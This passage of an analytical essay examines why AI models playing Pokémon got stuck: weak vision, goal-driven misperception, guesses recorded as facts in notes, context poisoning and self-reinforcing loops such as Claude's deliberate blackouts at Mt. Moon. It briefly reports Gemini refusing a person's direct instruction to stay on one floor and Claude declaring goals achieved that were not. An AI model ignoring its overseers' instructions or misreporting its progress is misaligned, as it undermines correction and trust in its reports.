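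Newer models have similar trouble outside Pokémon. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for AI agents, examined wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In web tasks, 78 per cent of the errors came from failing to locate the right element on the page. Across the benchmark, most failures arose while the model was interpreting the visual input, before any high-level planning. Gemini itself sorted the errors into categories, and people checked a sample of 100.

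A model's memory of a game's map can hide poor vision. Over 2,000 turns of the fan-made game, Fable wrote "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed. It got about a third as far through the story, measured by how long a human would take to play that far. Hu concludes that Fable's weak point is turning pixels into a map of its surroundings. But the fan-made game also had a much harder opening maze, so the difference can't be attributed to memory alone.

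A model might also see an object reasonably well but report what it expected instead. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured this in eleven open models, using pictures that contradict a common expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They first asked each question without the picture and kept only the cases in which the model gave the expected answer. When they then showed the picture, the models gave the answer that matched it in 64 to 82 per cent of cases and otherwise kept to the expected one.

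The researchers also blurred the pictures and measured how strongly each model favoured the expected answer beforehand. When they blurred the picture at the size the model receives, the heaviest blur lowered the share of correct answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak or strong. A stronger expectation also lowered the share of correct answers in nearly every model. The two effects were additive when measured in log-odds.

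If the same holds for Pokémon, weak vision and expectation are compatible explanations. The Game Boy's coarse pixels would make any model more likely to fall back on what it expects, and a long search for an elevator would lead it to expect one. This comparison is tentative, though, because clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation between cases. The expectations in the experiment also came from training, while Claude's came partly from its current goal.

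The experiment is also relevant to a tool in Claude's newer harness that enlarges part of the screen. Vankadaru and DuTell found that sharpening the unexpected object did not make the open models they tested report it more often, and cropping the picture to the object made most of them report it less often. Enlarging part of the screen may therefore do little to correct a model's existing belief about what is there.

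*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a search goal changes which parts of a picture a model treats as important. It used 2,413 photographs of scenes that did not contain the object being searched for. When a Qwen model had the search goal, the areas it favoured matched where people look during a search (correlation 0.45) much better than where they look with no goal (0.19). This fits Claude's failure to notice the arrows, but it is not evidence that a goal makes a model see something that is absent. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) is closer to the elevator case. It found that models often report seeing an essential part of an object after someone has removed that part from the picture.

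However, models sometimes trust a picture when they should rely on what they already know. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested five models on questions they were told to answer from general knowledge, while showing them a picture altered to contradict it. Their accuracy fell from 86–96 per cent to 18–56 per cent because they reported what they saw. A general tendency to ignore images therefore cannot explain Claude's errors. Any explanation has to account for why Claude relied on expectation in those particular cases.

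### The Victory Road switch

A model can also describe an object correctly but fail to do anything sensible with it. Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, is the best place to look for this failure. In its boulder puzzles, each floor switch looks different from the tiles around it.

Opus 4.6 reached the cave after about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but this method became hopeless as the puzzles grew. According to the viewers' main account of the run, Opus 4.6 got stuck because it couldn't see the switches, and neither could Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 could see them without enlarging the picture, and it went on to finish the game.

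Another viewer recalled instead that Opus 4.6, and perhaps Opus 4.5, did notice that the tile looked unusual and suggested various things it might be. Often the model assumed the tile was an item and ignored it, because it gave items low priority. At other times it dismissed the tile as floor decoration. Occasionally it wrote that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It once made a note of what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until the model deleted the note while tidying its files.

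If this recollection is right, Claude could see well enough at least some of the time but searched poorly. It seldom tried to find the target before moving the boulder. When it did, it would turn to a ladder or another open tile instead, then go back to testing walls for invisible doors. The one walkable tile that looked different from the rest should have been a strong candidate for the target. Opus 4.5 had lost a lot of time in Silph Co. by undervaluing items, and a milder form of that tendency may have contributed here too.

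Opus 4.7's success does not show which of the two accounts is right. It had better vision, but its harness also let it store screenshots and enter longer sequences of buttons. Earlier versions had used the move Dig to leave caves when they were stuck, which reset the puzzles, but Opus 4.7 had thrown away the item that teaches it. Seeing a switch was not enough to solve a puzzle, because Opus 4.7 had recorded one in both its notes and its screenshots and still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing a boulder to the left.

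An experiment on saved screens could separate the explanations. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, used a suitable design with medical images. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on pictures of the chest and showed each picture to four models under two instructions, one to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected, and the other to count pairs of ribs. When asked to describe everything, the models reported the star in 79 to 96 per cent of cases. When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never reported it, and two Claude models did so about half the time. Shin counted an omission only if the same model had reported the same object when asked to describe everything, so an inability to detect the object could not explain it. The results show how much a task can change what a model reports, though a model that left the star out of an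 answer about ribs may still have registered it.

For Victory Road, a researcher could show Opus 4.6 a screen that contains a switch, with no history or goal, and ask it to describe every distinct tile. If the model leaves out the switch, its vision is too weak. If it describes the switch only when its usual notes and goals are absent, the context is interfering with what it reports. If it describes the switch both with and without that context but still pushes the boulder somewhere else, the fault is in how it searches or reasons. The result might differ between switches, so the test would need many screens and several attempts at each.

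The elevator case needs a different comparison because Claude reported an object that wasn't there. The researcher could show Claude the same picture of the tables several times and change only the object it is supposed to look for. If Claude calls the tables an elevator even when it has no goal, they simply look like one to it. If it calls them an elevator when it wants an elevator and a shop counter when it wants a shop, the goal is influencing its answer.

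Hu plans to test how much a model relies on remembered maps, which neither comparison would reveal, by running FireRed with its familiar graphics and a rearranged map. A model that relies on its memory would walk confidently to where places used to be, while one that reads the screen should detect that they are gone.

*Where It Breaks* (2026) shows why a model's vision is worth testing separately even when it seems good. In its test, a model read 24 still screens from Pac-Man and got 37,797 of 37,800 squares right. The three mistakes included walls read as empty space and a ghost read as a door. Even one wrong square can matter in a maze, as it did for Claude with the tree outside Erika's Gym.

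## How a guess became a recorded fact

A model that misreads one screen can correct itself when it sees the next screenshot. The harness also keeps clearing the history, so a mistake lasts for days only if it remains after the history is cleared. Some of the most persistent mistakes on the streams remained because the model had written them down.

The process has four steps:

1. The model makes a guess about the game, such as which building is the Pokémon Center.
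2. It writes the guess into its notes, goals or summary without its provenance. Provenance is a record of where a statement came from, such as the screen, the game's memory, a character's remark, the model's training or a guess.
3. The harness clears the history, so the screenshot and the reasoning behind the guess leave the context.
4. The model rereads its own sentence, finds no sign that it was ever a guess, and plans from it as an established fact.

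Claude's notes from its first visit to Cerulean City on the public stream illustrate the second step. They placed Claude directly in front of the Pokémon Center, with coordinates, when it was outside an ordinary house. The entry for the shop included a sign reading "MART" as evidence, while the entry for the Pokémon Center had only a blue roof and a range of coordinates but looked just as precise. Claude noticed the mistake a few steps later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened, and it still had its recent screenshots and reasoning. If the harness had cleared that history first, Claude would have had the coordinates with no sign that they were uncertain.

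In that version of the harness, Claude wrote the summary itself, and the summary then appeared as Claude's own first message in the next conversation. A word like "probably" is easy to lose in a summary, because it takes up space and seldom changes what to do next. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of errors in AI agents, lists summaries that omit or distort crucial details as one source of bad memories. It uses the term "memorization hallucination" for the fourth step, in which an agent assumes its memory is accurate without checking. Claude's standing instruction to rely on its stored memories probably made it even less likely to check.

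A correct guess can enter the notes in the same way, as Claude Fable 5's early note about Oak's Parcel did. This did no harm because Fable's memory was right, whereas Gemini's memory of TEA came from the wrong game. Writing down guesses is often useful, but a model that rereads them needs a way to tell which ones it has checked.

An experiment outside Pokémon provides more direct evidence that stored sentences affect later behaviour. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, without a task. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's context and reset the island but kept the agent's memory files. One agent recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock. It later tried again at a greater height and succeeded, then discovered that throwing the rock produced new building blocks.

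After the thirty hours, the researchers gave the agents measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and edited their memory files. Deleting a false belief improved performance, while deleting the description of a technique made the agents worse at the task that required it. The agents received only text, which gave the position and shape of every object, so poor vision cannot explain their false beliefs.

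### The blackouts at Mt. Moon

The best-documented case in Pokémon comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time at Mt. Moon in March 2025, during the run in which it needed about 69 hours to get past the cave. Engadget and the post *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* call this the third run, and the post describes the first as basically a test. Some viewers count only the runs on the public stream and call it the second. The post's 78-hour figure is for the previous run.

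After about 25 hours at the cave, Claude lost a battle and blacked out, which returned it to the near side of the mountain. It concluded that it had woken up on the far side, probably after this blackout, though the accounts do not give an exact time. It had no good reason to think so, but it added the cave to its list of achieved goals and deleted its notes on the routes through it.

From then on, whenever Claude was in the cave, it concluded that it had gone backwards and decided to get out by letting all its Pokémon faint. It wrote a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", relied on it and neglected its other files. One viewer counted at least eight deliberate losses in a row. After each one, Claude searched outside for the road to Cerulean City, bumped into walls for a while, wandered back into the cave and lost on purpose again.

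Each change to the files made the mistake harder to discover. Once Claude had recorded the cave as cleared, progress towards the exit looked like a wrong turn. The deleted notes might have shown that Claude had never found the way through, and it would have needed them to cross the cave. The strategy file gave Claude something to do whenever it was lost, so it had less reason to check why it kept ending up in the same place.

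Claude also wrote down a route to Cerulean City that led from Route 4 to Route 3 and then to a northern part of Route 4. The route was wrong, but Claude treated it as "confirmed". The blackout may have convinced Claude that it had already crossed the mountain. Because the road is called Route 4 on both sides, Claude may also have found it plausible that the road continued from where it stood.

If the belief began with the blackout at 25 hours and lasted until Claude left the cave for Cerulean City, it persisted for up to 44 hours, or about 11,000 actions at the run's early pace of 250 an hour. The critic had earlier agreed that Claude was past the cave. Claude decided to go through it after the critic pointed out that Claude was in a loop. The viewers did not report whether Claude also corrected its files.

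A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recalls that in the previous run, too, the knowledge base was almost entirely false by the end, both about how far Claude had got and about how to get further. Claude kept exploring the southern wall of Cerulean City until the run ended. The post itself attributes this to Claude's failure to talk to Bill. The two accounts are compatible, because the way south opens only after the player has met Bill, and Claude's notes were full of false claims about what to do instead.

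### Whether losing on purpose was a solution

Engadget describes the deliberate blackouts as a way to escape from Mt. Moon and one of the "more novel solutions" that Claude developed. It treats the deletion of the notes as a separate planning failure in the same episode.

This more favourable reading has some basis. Losing on purpose gets the player out of a cave and heals the team, so a player who is lost and has a weak team might reasonably choose it. If Claude only wanted to get out of the cave, its method worked every time.

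Claude's larger aim was to reach Cerulean City, but each blackout took it back to the wrong side of the mountain. In a passage that one viewer copied from the stream, Claude wrote that it had already verified the path to the city and could not find a direct exit from the cave, so its best option was to lose a battle. That blackout, at least, depended on the false record. But the passage comes from a later repetition, and Claude may have had a different reason the first time. It could have started with the improvised escape that Engadget describes, then made it a routine because of what its files contained.

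Claude was still trying to advance in the game when it repeatedly sacrificed its team, but it was wrong about where it was. Some viewers saw the sacrifices as a sign of misalignment, meaning that Claude was pursuing aims its developers had not intended, but the passage doesn't support that interpretation.

The strategy file was Claude's own diagnosis of its trouble. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) gives experimental evidence that such diagnoses can go wrong repeatedly. It studied agents that write a reflection on what went wrong after a failed attempt and use it in later attempts, on either simulated household errands or programming problems. The agents sometimes stored a confident but incorrect interpretation of the task and kept acting on it, even though every attempt started with the correct task.

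In 16 of the household environments, none of the agents' 121 reflections mentioned the correct target object. The researchers then replaced the agents' own diagnoses with details of the failure that a program extracted from the attempt's record. Mentions of the correct object rose from 0 to 86 per cent, and a measure of how often agents kept relying on incorrect reflections fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agents solved only 3 of the 16 environments. Even with accurate notes, Claude might likewise have spent many more hours in Mt. Moon, as it had in the previous run.

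### Context poisoning

Google calls misinformation about the game state "context poisoning" when it has spread to many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. Google reports that this poisoning "can often take a very long time to undo". Meanwhile, the model may ignore common sense and repeat the same false statement.

Suppose Gemini wrongly concludes that it needs a certain item. It sets a primary goal of finding the item and a secondary goal of finding someone who has it. The next summary mentions the search, and the critic, which reads the same context, may suggest places to look. The context now contains several statements that seem to support each other, although they all come from one guess. If Gemini removes the item from its goals but leaves it in the summary, it may read the summary later and put the goal back.

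*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways a stored error can do harm. Propagation is the error's effect on behaviour. Reproduction happens when that behaviour leads the model to write the error into a new piece of memory. In the example, Gemini spends 100 turns looking for the item. The summary then accurately reports the search, which gives Gemini a new reason to continue it.

*KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for the tendency of false claims to survive when a model repeatedly writes a new memory from the previous one. Gemini's harness rewrote memories this way whenever it recompressed the summaries. By then it had cleared the original actions, so Gemini could no longer check the summaries against them. A false claim in the first summary could therefore survive the next round because nothing contradicted it.

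Repetition may also make a statement more influential. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to visit places that its notes mentioned often, which is the opposite of good exploration. Once, in Mt. Moon, it got to a ladder it had rarely reached before, then ran back to one it had seen hundreds of times to find out where that one led. This is one viewer's impression, and Claude may have had other reasons for going back. If the impression is right, a long search for a nonexistent place would produce many notes about it, which would encourage Claude to search for it again.

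Gemini also developed a blackout strategy for leaving an area, which Google attributes to context poisoning. But Google does not say what the false information was, where this happened or how often. The case is therefore much weaker evidence than Claude's of how a false record leads to a strategy.

Gemini could also have chosen to black out without any false belief, because a blackout both heals a weak team and lets it escape. Google describes separate episodes in which Gemini's team was weak and its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape. Google calls this "panic" and observed that Gemini reasoned worse while it lasted. Two models in different harnesses came up with the same trick, but that is not strong evidence of a common cause, because the game makes the trick available to every player.

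### How extra copies could delay a correction

A simple calculation illustrates why copies matter. The numbers are hypothetical and do not come from any run.

Suppose a false statement appears in *k* places. At each review, the model corrects each copy with probability *q*, independently of the others. If any copy survives, the error returns to all *k* places before the next review. The error disappears only when a single review corrects every copy, which happens with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup> and so takes 1/*q*<sup>*k*</sup> reviews on average.

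With *q* = 0.5, a single copy takes 2 reviews on average, and four copies take 16. If there is one review every 100 turns, as with Gemini's summaries, that is 200 turns for one copy and 1,600 for four. At about 90 turns an hour, the pace of Gemini's second run, the average delay is about two hours for one copy and about eighteen for four.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a surviving copy restores the others. If corrections last, the model can correct the copies one by one, and correcting four takes only about 3.5 reviews.

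| Copies | Average turns if a surviving copy restores the rest | Average turns if corrected copies stay corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | about 270 |
| 4 | 1,600 | about 350 |

Real corrections are also unlikely to be independent. A model that detects a mistake may fix every copy it can see at once, so four copies would take little longer to correct than one. But copies that agree might make the model less likely to correct any of them. If *q* fell to 0.25, four copies would take 256 reviews, or 25,600 turns, which is about 70 per cent of Gemini's second run.

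The calculation also leaves out effects that could help Gemini correct errors. A corrected statement could spread to other parts of the context just as a false one does, and the critic's frequent reviews gave Gemini more chances to notice a mistake. Neither Google nor the viewers measured how often Gemini corrected a copy or how often an old copy brought the error back, so the calculation cannot explain how long any actual fixation lasted.

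It does suggest that removing every copy at once is better than correcting each one separately. Restarting the game with empty notes does this, and so would wiping the whole memory mid-run, but either would also remove everything true that the model had written down.

### Deleting true notes

Models also deleted true notes on their own. Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its description of a switch in Victory Road, which a viewer recalling the episode described as one of its most valuable notes.

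Without the note, Opus 4.6 no longer had a description to compare with the screen. It had to work out again which tile might be a switch, and it often didn't try. But the missing note can explain only part of the months it spent in Victory Road, because it was already having trouble with the puzzles before it wrote the description.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had deleted its notes on Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed that it had finished with the cave. Given that belief, deleting the routes was sensible. The viewer's account of Opus 4.6 mentions only an excessive clean-up, not a false belief of that kind. Better judgement about whether a goal was complete would have saved the Mt. Moon notes, whereas Opus 4.6 needed to recognise that its description of the switch would still be useful.

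A missing note is harder to notice than a false one. If Claude's notes place a Pokémon Center where there is an ordinary house, Claude may discover the mistake when it reaches the building. But if Claude deletes its only description of a switch, nothing on the screen will show that the note is missing, and Claude may not realise that it once had the information.

Keeping everything also has drawbacks. The agents in Cloos and colleagues' experiment rarely deleted what they had written, and their files grew roughly in proportion to their time on the island. That protected useful techniques but left false beliefs in place until an agent happened to test them. Recording where each belief came from could help with both problems. An agent that had noted "Pushing the boulder onto this tile opened the barrier" would have a reason to keep its description of the tile, and if it had written "I woke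 up at a Pokémon Center and think it is past Mt. Moon", it could see that it should check this before deleting the map.

Storing the original evidence also preserves provenance. Opus 4.7 had a stored screenshot of the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City, which let it look at the building again instead of relying on its first description. However, a screenshot cannot show whether something has changed since it was taken.

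### The Cinnabar Mansion

Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where the player has to find the Secret Key that unlocks the island's gym. The changing layout was a constant difficulty, because switches inside the mansion open some barriers and close others. The mansion took more than twice as many steps as Silph Co. and accounted for nearly half of the 230,000 steps Opus 4.5 had taken by the time it was stuck in Victory Road.

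According to one viewer, Claude could not link pressing a switch to changes in which barriers were open, and it kept writing down its mistaken conclusions. The viewer thought Claude eventually found the key largely by luck.

Claude can misread a barrier in such a building and record a false statement. It can also correctly record that a passage is open, then press a switch that closes it. If the note omits the switch positions, Claude may later treat the open passage as permanent. It might then conclude that it is in the wrong room, or that another part of its map is wrong, and record that too.

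The viewer's account does not include the text of the notes, so we cannot tell how much each kind of error contributed. The mansion case seems to have involved many small errors, and correcting any one of them might have made little difference. At Mt. Moon, by contrast, a single false conclusion can explain most of what Claude did.

Opus 4.5 could take useful notes. Shortly before, it had got through the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps with a fairly disciplined search, and it later used its notes to return quickly for the Gold Teeth. The notes may have worked so much better there than in the mansion because the Safari Zone's layout doesn't change, so a correct note about a path stays correct. But the mansion also required Claude to see whether barriers were open and to reason about how the switches affected them, and it could have failed at either even with perfect notes.

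### The comparison with amnesia

Several viewers compared Claude to a person who cannot form new memories. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* mentioned *Memento*, a film about a man with this condition who depends on notes and photographs. Another viewer later compared Opus 4.5 to someone with anterograde amnesia who must constantly write notes to keep track of their life.

The comparison describes Claude's dependence on its files well. After the harness cleared the history, Claude could not remember walking a route, but it could follow its own directions. Opus 4.5 could usually repeat something it had done once if it had written down how, but a single wrong assumption in a note could hold it up for days. When Claude read its notes, it could see what it had concluded but not recall why.

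The comparison to a person with amnesia fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well. Viewers found that this model took notes diligently but seldom seemed to read them. The blackout strategy file was an exception, which the model followed faithfully even though the strategy was bad. Memory loss alone doesn't explain why it would follow that file and ignore most of the others.

Comparing Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia understates Claude's difficulty in one respect. People with the condition can often still learn new skills, even if they do not remember practising them. Claude's underlying model did not change during a run, so after thousands of steps in a cave, it was no better at reading the walls unless something in its context helped.

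The comparison also doesn't explain how the mistake at Mt. Moon began. Claude drew the wrong conclusion right after a blackout, when the events leading up to it were probably still in its context. Memory loss became important later, when Claude had deleted its notes and the harness had cleared the history, because Claude could no longer check what had happened.

For a while, Claude might even have done better without notes. When it woke up at the Pokémon Center, it would have had no reason to think it had already got through the cave. It would probably have gone in and looked for the way through, and if it had got close to the exit, it would not have lost on purpose to get back out.

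## Why contrary evidence often failed to change the belief

Notes can preserve a false belief after a model's history is cleared, but the model also gets a new screenshot and new facts from the game at every step. In many of the longest delays, this information contradicted the belief and the model kept it anyway. *Research Notes* examines this most closely, through an anonymous tester's April 2025 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on nearly the same harness. His version had none of the elaborate note files used in the public streams, so long-term notes cannot fully explain what he saw.

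### Three models on nearly the same harness

All three models persisted in their mistakes, and o3 was the worst. One of its runs began better than any other the tester had watched. The model walked straight to the staircase in the opening bedroom, which he had never seen another model do. After a short delay at the front door, it went to Professor Oak's laboratory to choose its first Pokémon.

The three starter Pokémon are on a table, in capsules called Poké Balls. o3 became convinced the balls were two tiles to the left of where they were. It spent hundreds of actions in a narrow part of the room, talking to Oak and the player's rival, and picked up Charmander, which it hadn't meant to choose. Getting the wrong Pokémon was a strong hint that its coordinates for the balls were wrong, and the balls were visible the whole time.

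The tester also saw o3 wander the opening bedroom for hundreds of actions because it mistook the bed for a staircase. In a third case, o3 firmly believed it had found a Pokémon Center and pursued that belief for 800 actions, at a cost of about $100.

Extra instructions did not fix this problem in o3. The tester believed o3 held on to its mistakes because it kept track of its context better than the other two models did. He thought this might be the only thing stopping o3 from being clearly the best of the three.

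Claude made the same kind of error, but the tester found it "noticeably better" at occasionally stopping to dismiss its own earlier claims as nonsense. He thought this might be Claude's strongest advantage. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, published shortly before, reports his early opinion that Claude gave up hopeless objectives faster, though it says the differences between the models were fairly subtle. Both reports come from the same person, so they are not independent evidence.

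The tester's impression rests on a few informal runs, and the set-up may have favoured Claude. An Anthropic employee wrote the underlying harness, and the tester made his first round of changes while watching Claude play. But o3's more frequent summaries and critiques should have given it more chances to drop a mistake, unless the summaries repeated it. Claude was also a weak standard of comparison, since the same version spent many hours on the public stream looking for a path around Mt. Moon.

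The tester feared that o3 might stay in a loop forever without a drastic intervention, such as wiping its whole context every 1,000 steps if it had not left a location. But o3 did finish the game with a more elaborate harness that gave it more help. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that o3 took 18,184 steps and its successor, GPT-5, took 6,470. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has beaten FireRed using only the screen image, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. However, finishing times don't show how often a model got stuck.

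### When text outweighed the screen

According to the tester, both Gemini and o3 would believe an obvious mistake in their conversation history or on their map "despite direct visual evidence in contradiction". He found this especially clear with his tool for labelling map squares, because the harness showed each label both in the text and on the screenshot. Occasionally a model labelled a random patch of ground as an entrance, which could distract it for up to hundreds of actions. If it checked the label against the screenshot, it would see the same label there.

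The models' knowledge of the game was no better than the screen at correcting the false belief. All three knew where Oak first appears but still spent hundreds of actions on his aide. The tester attributed this to a poor grasp of reality, meaning that the models could not tell what was probably or definitely true from what was unlikely or impossible.

The models had some reason to trust text over screenshots. They misread the screen constantly, so one more screenshot that seemed to contradict a note was weak evidence against it. But the notes came from the same unreliable reading of the screen. o3's coordinates for the Poké Balls, for example, were its own earlier reading of the room, and writing them down did not make them more reliable.

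Contrary text did not always change the models' beliefs either. The models disputed the harness's location label and tried to walk through objects it had marked with red squares. Gemini became so confused in the Rocket Hideout that Joel Zhang told it directly to stay on one floor and solve the maze there, but it refused and left the floor. The models' own conclusions seem to have influenced them more than text from elsewhere, perhaps because a long history contains so many of those conclusions and only one line from the harness, though nobody tested this.

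The models could sometimes see the right answer once something made them look for it. After trying to enter a building from every side, they would write that they had inspected the image carefully and found the door at a certain square, then walk in. The tester wondered why they hadn't inspected it carefully 200 actions earlier. A commenter on *Research Notes*, who worked mostly with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that mentioning a feature, such as the red exit mat, often helped a model notice and use it, even if he didn't say where it was. In those cases the image contained enough information, and the model had been using its text to decide what to look for.

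### Results that fitted either belief

An observation supports a belief only if it would have been less likely had the belief been false. When Claude deliberately blacked out at Mt. Moon, it would wake up at the same Pokémon Center whether that building was before the cave or beyond it, so waking up there was not evidence that the strategy had worked. Yet one viewer saw Claude celebrate each return as a success.

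The viewer quoted at length in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* thought this was a general weakness. He said Claude 3.7 Sonnet would see something at random, announce that it had achieved its goal, and delete its files on the subject. In his view, a good memory system could not help if the model misjudged what had just happened.

The tester's harness also relied partly on the model to judge its own success, by letting it mark a checkpoint whenever it thought it had made meaningful progress. If the model went too long without marking one, the harness drew blue boxes over every square it had already visited, to push it to explore new areas. A model that wrongly believed it had made progress could have marked a checkpoint and so delayed this reminder when it needed it. The tester does not report that this happened, but it is an obvious risk in any harness that lets the model decide when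 it is stuck.

Treating ambiguous results as failures, the opposite error, would have helped in some of these cases. If Claude had counted a blackout as progress only after seeing Cerulean City, the strategy would have looked bad after one or two attempts.

### Searches that avoided the answer

A belief about where something is determines where the model looks, and so what evidence it finds. A viewer commenting on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* described Claude spending days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever walking more than 20 tiles that way. At other times it would leave the bottom-left corner of a room unexplored because it was convinced that the answer was not there, when in fact it was. Opus 4.5 similarly ignored items on the ground during its weeks in Silph Co.

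After a search like this, Claude could truthfully record that it had looked for days and found nothing against its belief, but that was evidence only about the places it had searched.

The tester tried to break this pattern with blue boxes that showed the model where it had already been, but they worked "only slightly". He had more success in Viridian Forest when he told the model to treat the boxes as part of a depth-first search, a method for mazes in which the player follows one path to its end, returns to the last fork and tries the next path. Claude understood the idea and made a credible attempt, but lost confidence a short distance from the exit. The method is useful here because it makes the player visit every path, including those it believes lead nowhere, but it only works if the player sticks to it.

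Claude Opus 4.6 had the reverse problem in Victory Road. It correctly believed that each boulder belonged on a switch, but it tried tile after tile without finding the right one. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* reports that the model began to lose faith that there was a switch at all. It was right to respond to evidence, but it gave its failed search too much weight, because failing to find a switch is a good reason to doubt that it exists only if the searcher would probably have recognised it.

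The models did sometimes change their minds. Opus 4.6 gave up a true belief after a bad search, while Opus 4.5 kept a false one through an equally bad search. Neither model accurately judged how much a failed search should count as evidence.

### Blaming the game

When a prediction fails, a player can give up the belief behind it or blame something else. Claude once concluded that the game's memory must be wrong about which building it was in. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recounts that during Claude's second run, it walked in circles around Cerulean City, re-entered the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. It needed to talk to Bill but was unwilling to try anything new. Claude's developer abandoned the run after 35,000 actions.

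A player who concludes that the game is broken can explain any failure that way. Once Claude accepted this conclusion, it no longer took a locked door or an unhelpful character as a sign that its plan was wrong. The suspicion had some basis, since Pokémon Red has real bugs, such as the one involving the Lift Key, and the models were playing a modified copy through software that someone was still changing.

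The idea that the game was broken was also easy to check in Claude's case. Buttons still moved the character, and doors still opened. A game that responds normally everywhere except where the player's plan fails is probably working.

Claude Opus 4 was much more aware than Claude 3.7 Sonnet of how long it had been failing. Hershey told viewers that it would notice it had taken 100 steps over something and found this "very frustrating". He had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong. Yet *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* reports that Opus 4 got no further in the game. A model can notice that it is failing without knowing whether the fault lies in the game, its execution or a particular sentence in its notes, and it will keep failing if it settles on the wrong one.

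### Counting one guess several times

Repetition can make a belief stronger without any new evidence. Probability theory gives a simple way to see how much difference this could make. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the guess is right ÷ probability of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose a model guesses that a building is the Pokémon Center and writes the guess in its notes. A fair estimate of the odds that it is right is 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. Rereading the note gives the model no new evidence about the building, because the note would be the same whether the guess was right or wrong. The fraction in brackets is therefore 1, and the odds should stay at 1 to 4 however many times the model rereads the note.

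Suppose instead that the model treats every rereading as new evidence that doubles the odds. After five readings, the odds are 1/4 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 8, or 8 to 1.

| Rereadings | Odds if each one counts as new evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

This inflated confidence also weakens the effect of contrary evidence. Suppose the model cannot get into the building, and that this is four times as likely if the building is not a Pokémon Center. A model that had kept its odds at 1 to 4 would drop to 1 to 16, about 6 per cent, and would look elsewhere. The model that had reached 8 to 1 drops only to 2 to 1, which still favours a Pokémon Center, so it tries another side of the building. If it rereads its note twice before the next attempt, doubling its odds each time,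 it returns to 8 to 1, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

The doubling is invented for the example, and nobody measured how rereading affected the models' confidence. The model does learn something from its first reading after the harness clears the history, because the note records what it concluded when it still had the screenshot. It should then adopt the confidence it had at the time. But if the note states the guess as a plain fact, the model can't recover the original 1 to 4 and may well start from something much higher.

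Claude's note-taking habits made the problem worse, according to a commenter on *Research Notes*. Claude wrote many notes about its wrong ideas while it was struggling, but it might write only one note, or none, about the right solution, which seemed easy once Claude had found it. The number of notes in favour of an idea therefore reflected how long Claude had been stuck on it. A reader who treated that number as a measure of support would favour the ideas that had failed most often.

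The tester wondered whether the models were bad at Bayesian reasoning, though he said the description didn't feel quite right. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from outside games. It found that language models tend to move further in the direction they already lean, whereas a rational reasoner's next change of mind should not be predictable from its current belief. The example would fit that tendency, but it would also fit a model that never weighs evidence and only continues the text in front of it.

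### The Dig loop

By late April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was back in Mt. Moon on the public stream. It repeatedly entered the cave, got stuck, had its Pokémon Diglett use the move Dig, which returns the player to the start of the cave, and went in again. *Research Notes* reports more than 100 of these trips.

This loop could continue without a false belief, though it resembles the blackout strategy. Claude could correctly believe that it was in Mt. Moon, that it was lost and that Dig would get it out. Dig worked as expected every time. Claude failed to take into account that leaving threw away whatever progress it had made, and that it had already done this dozens of times. The account doesn't include Claude's reasoning, so false beliefs about the cave may have played a part on some of the trips.

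A commenter on *Research Notes* said such loops happen because the underlying model does not change while it plays. A model that returns to the same spot with similar text in its context tends to make the same choice, and the commenter thought notes did little to change this.

Another trip was also unlikely to succeed. If each trip had an independent chance of success of about 3 per cent or more, the probability of more than 100 failures in a row would be less than 5 per cent. The run as a whole had passed 200,000 actions, and Claude had made no notable gain since getting the move Flash at about 118,000.

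A player can get lost even with accurate information. After Gemini finished Pokémon Blue, the stream kept running, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon too. A comment on *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* suggests that having a complete map was part of the problem, because Gemini usually headed for unexplored areas and the cave had none left to lead it in the right direction.

The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. Reliable coordinates for the Poké Balls would have ended o3's search in the laboratory, if o3 had accepted them. Taking away Dig might have stopped Claude from repeatedly using it to leave Mt. Moon, and so might a running count of previous trips with a rule to try something else after the first few. Correcting Claude's facts would not have stopped it, because the facts it relied on could all have been right.

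### Human players get stuck too

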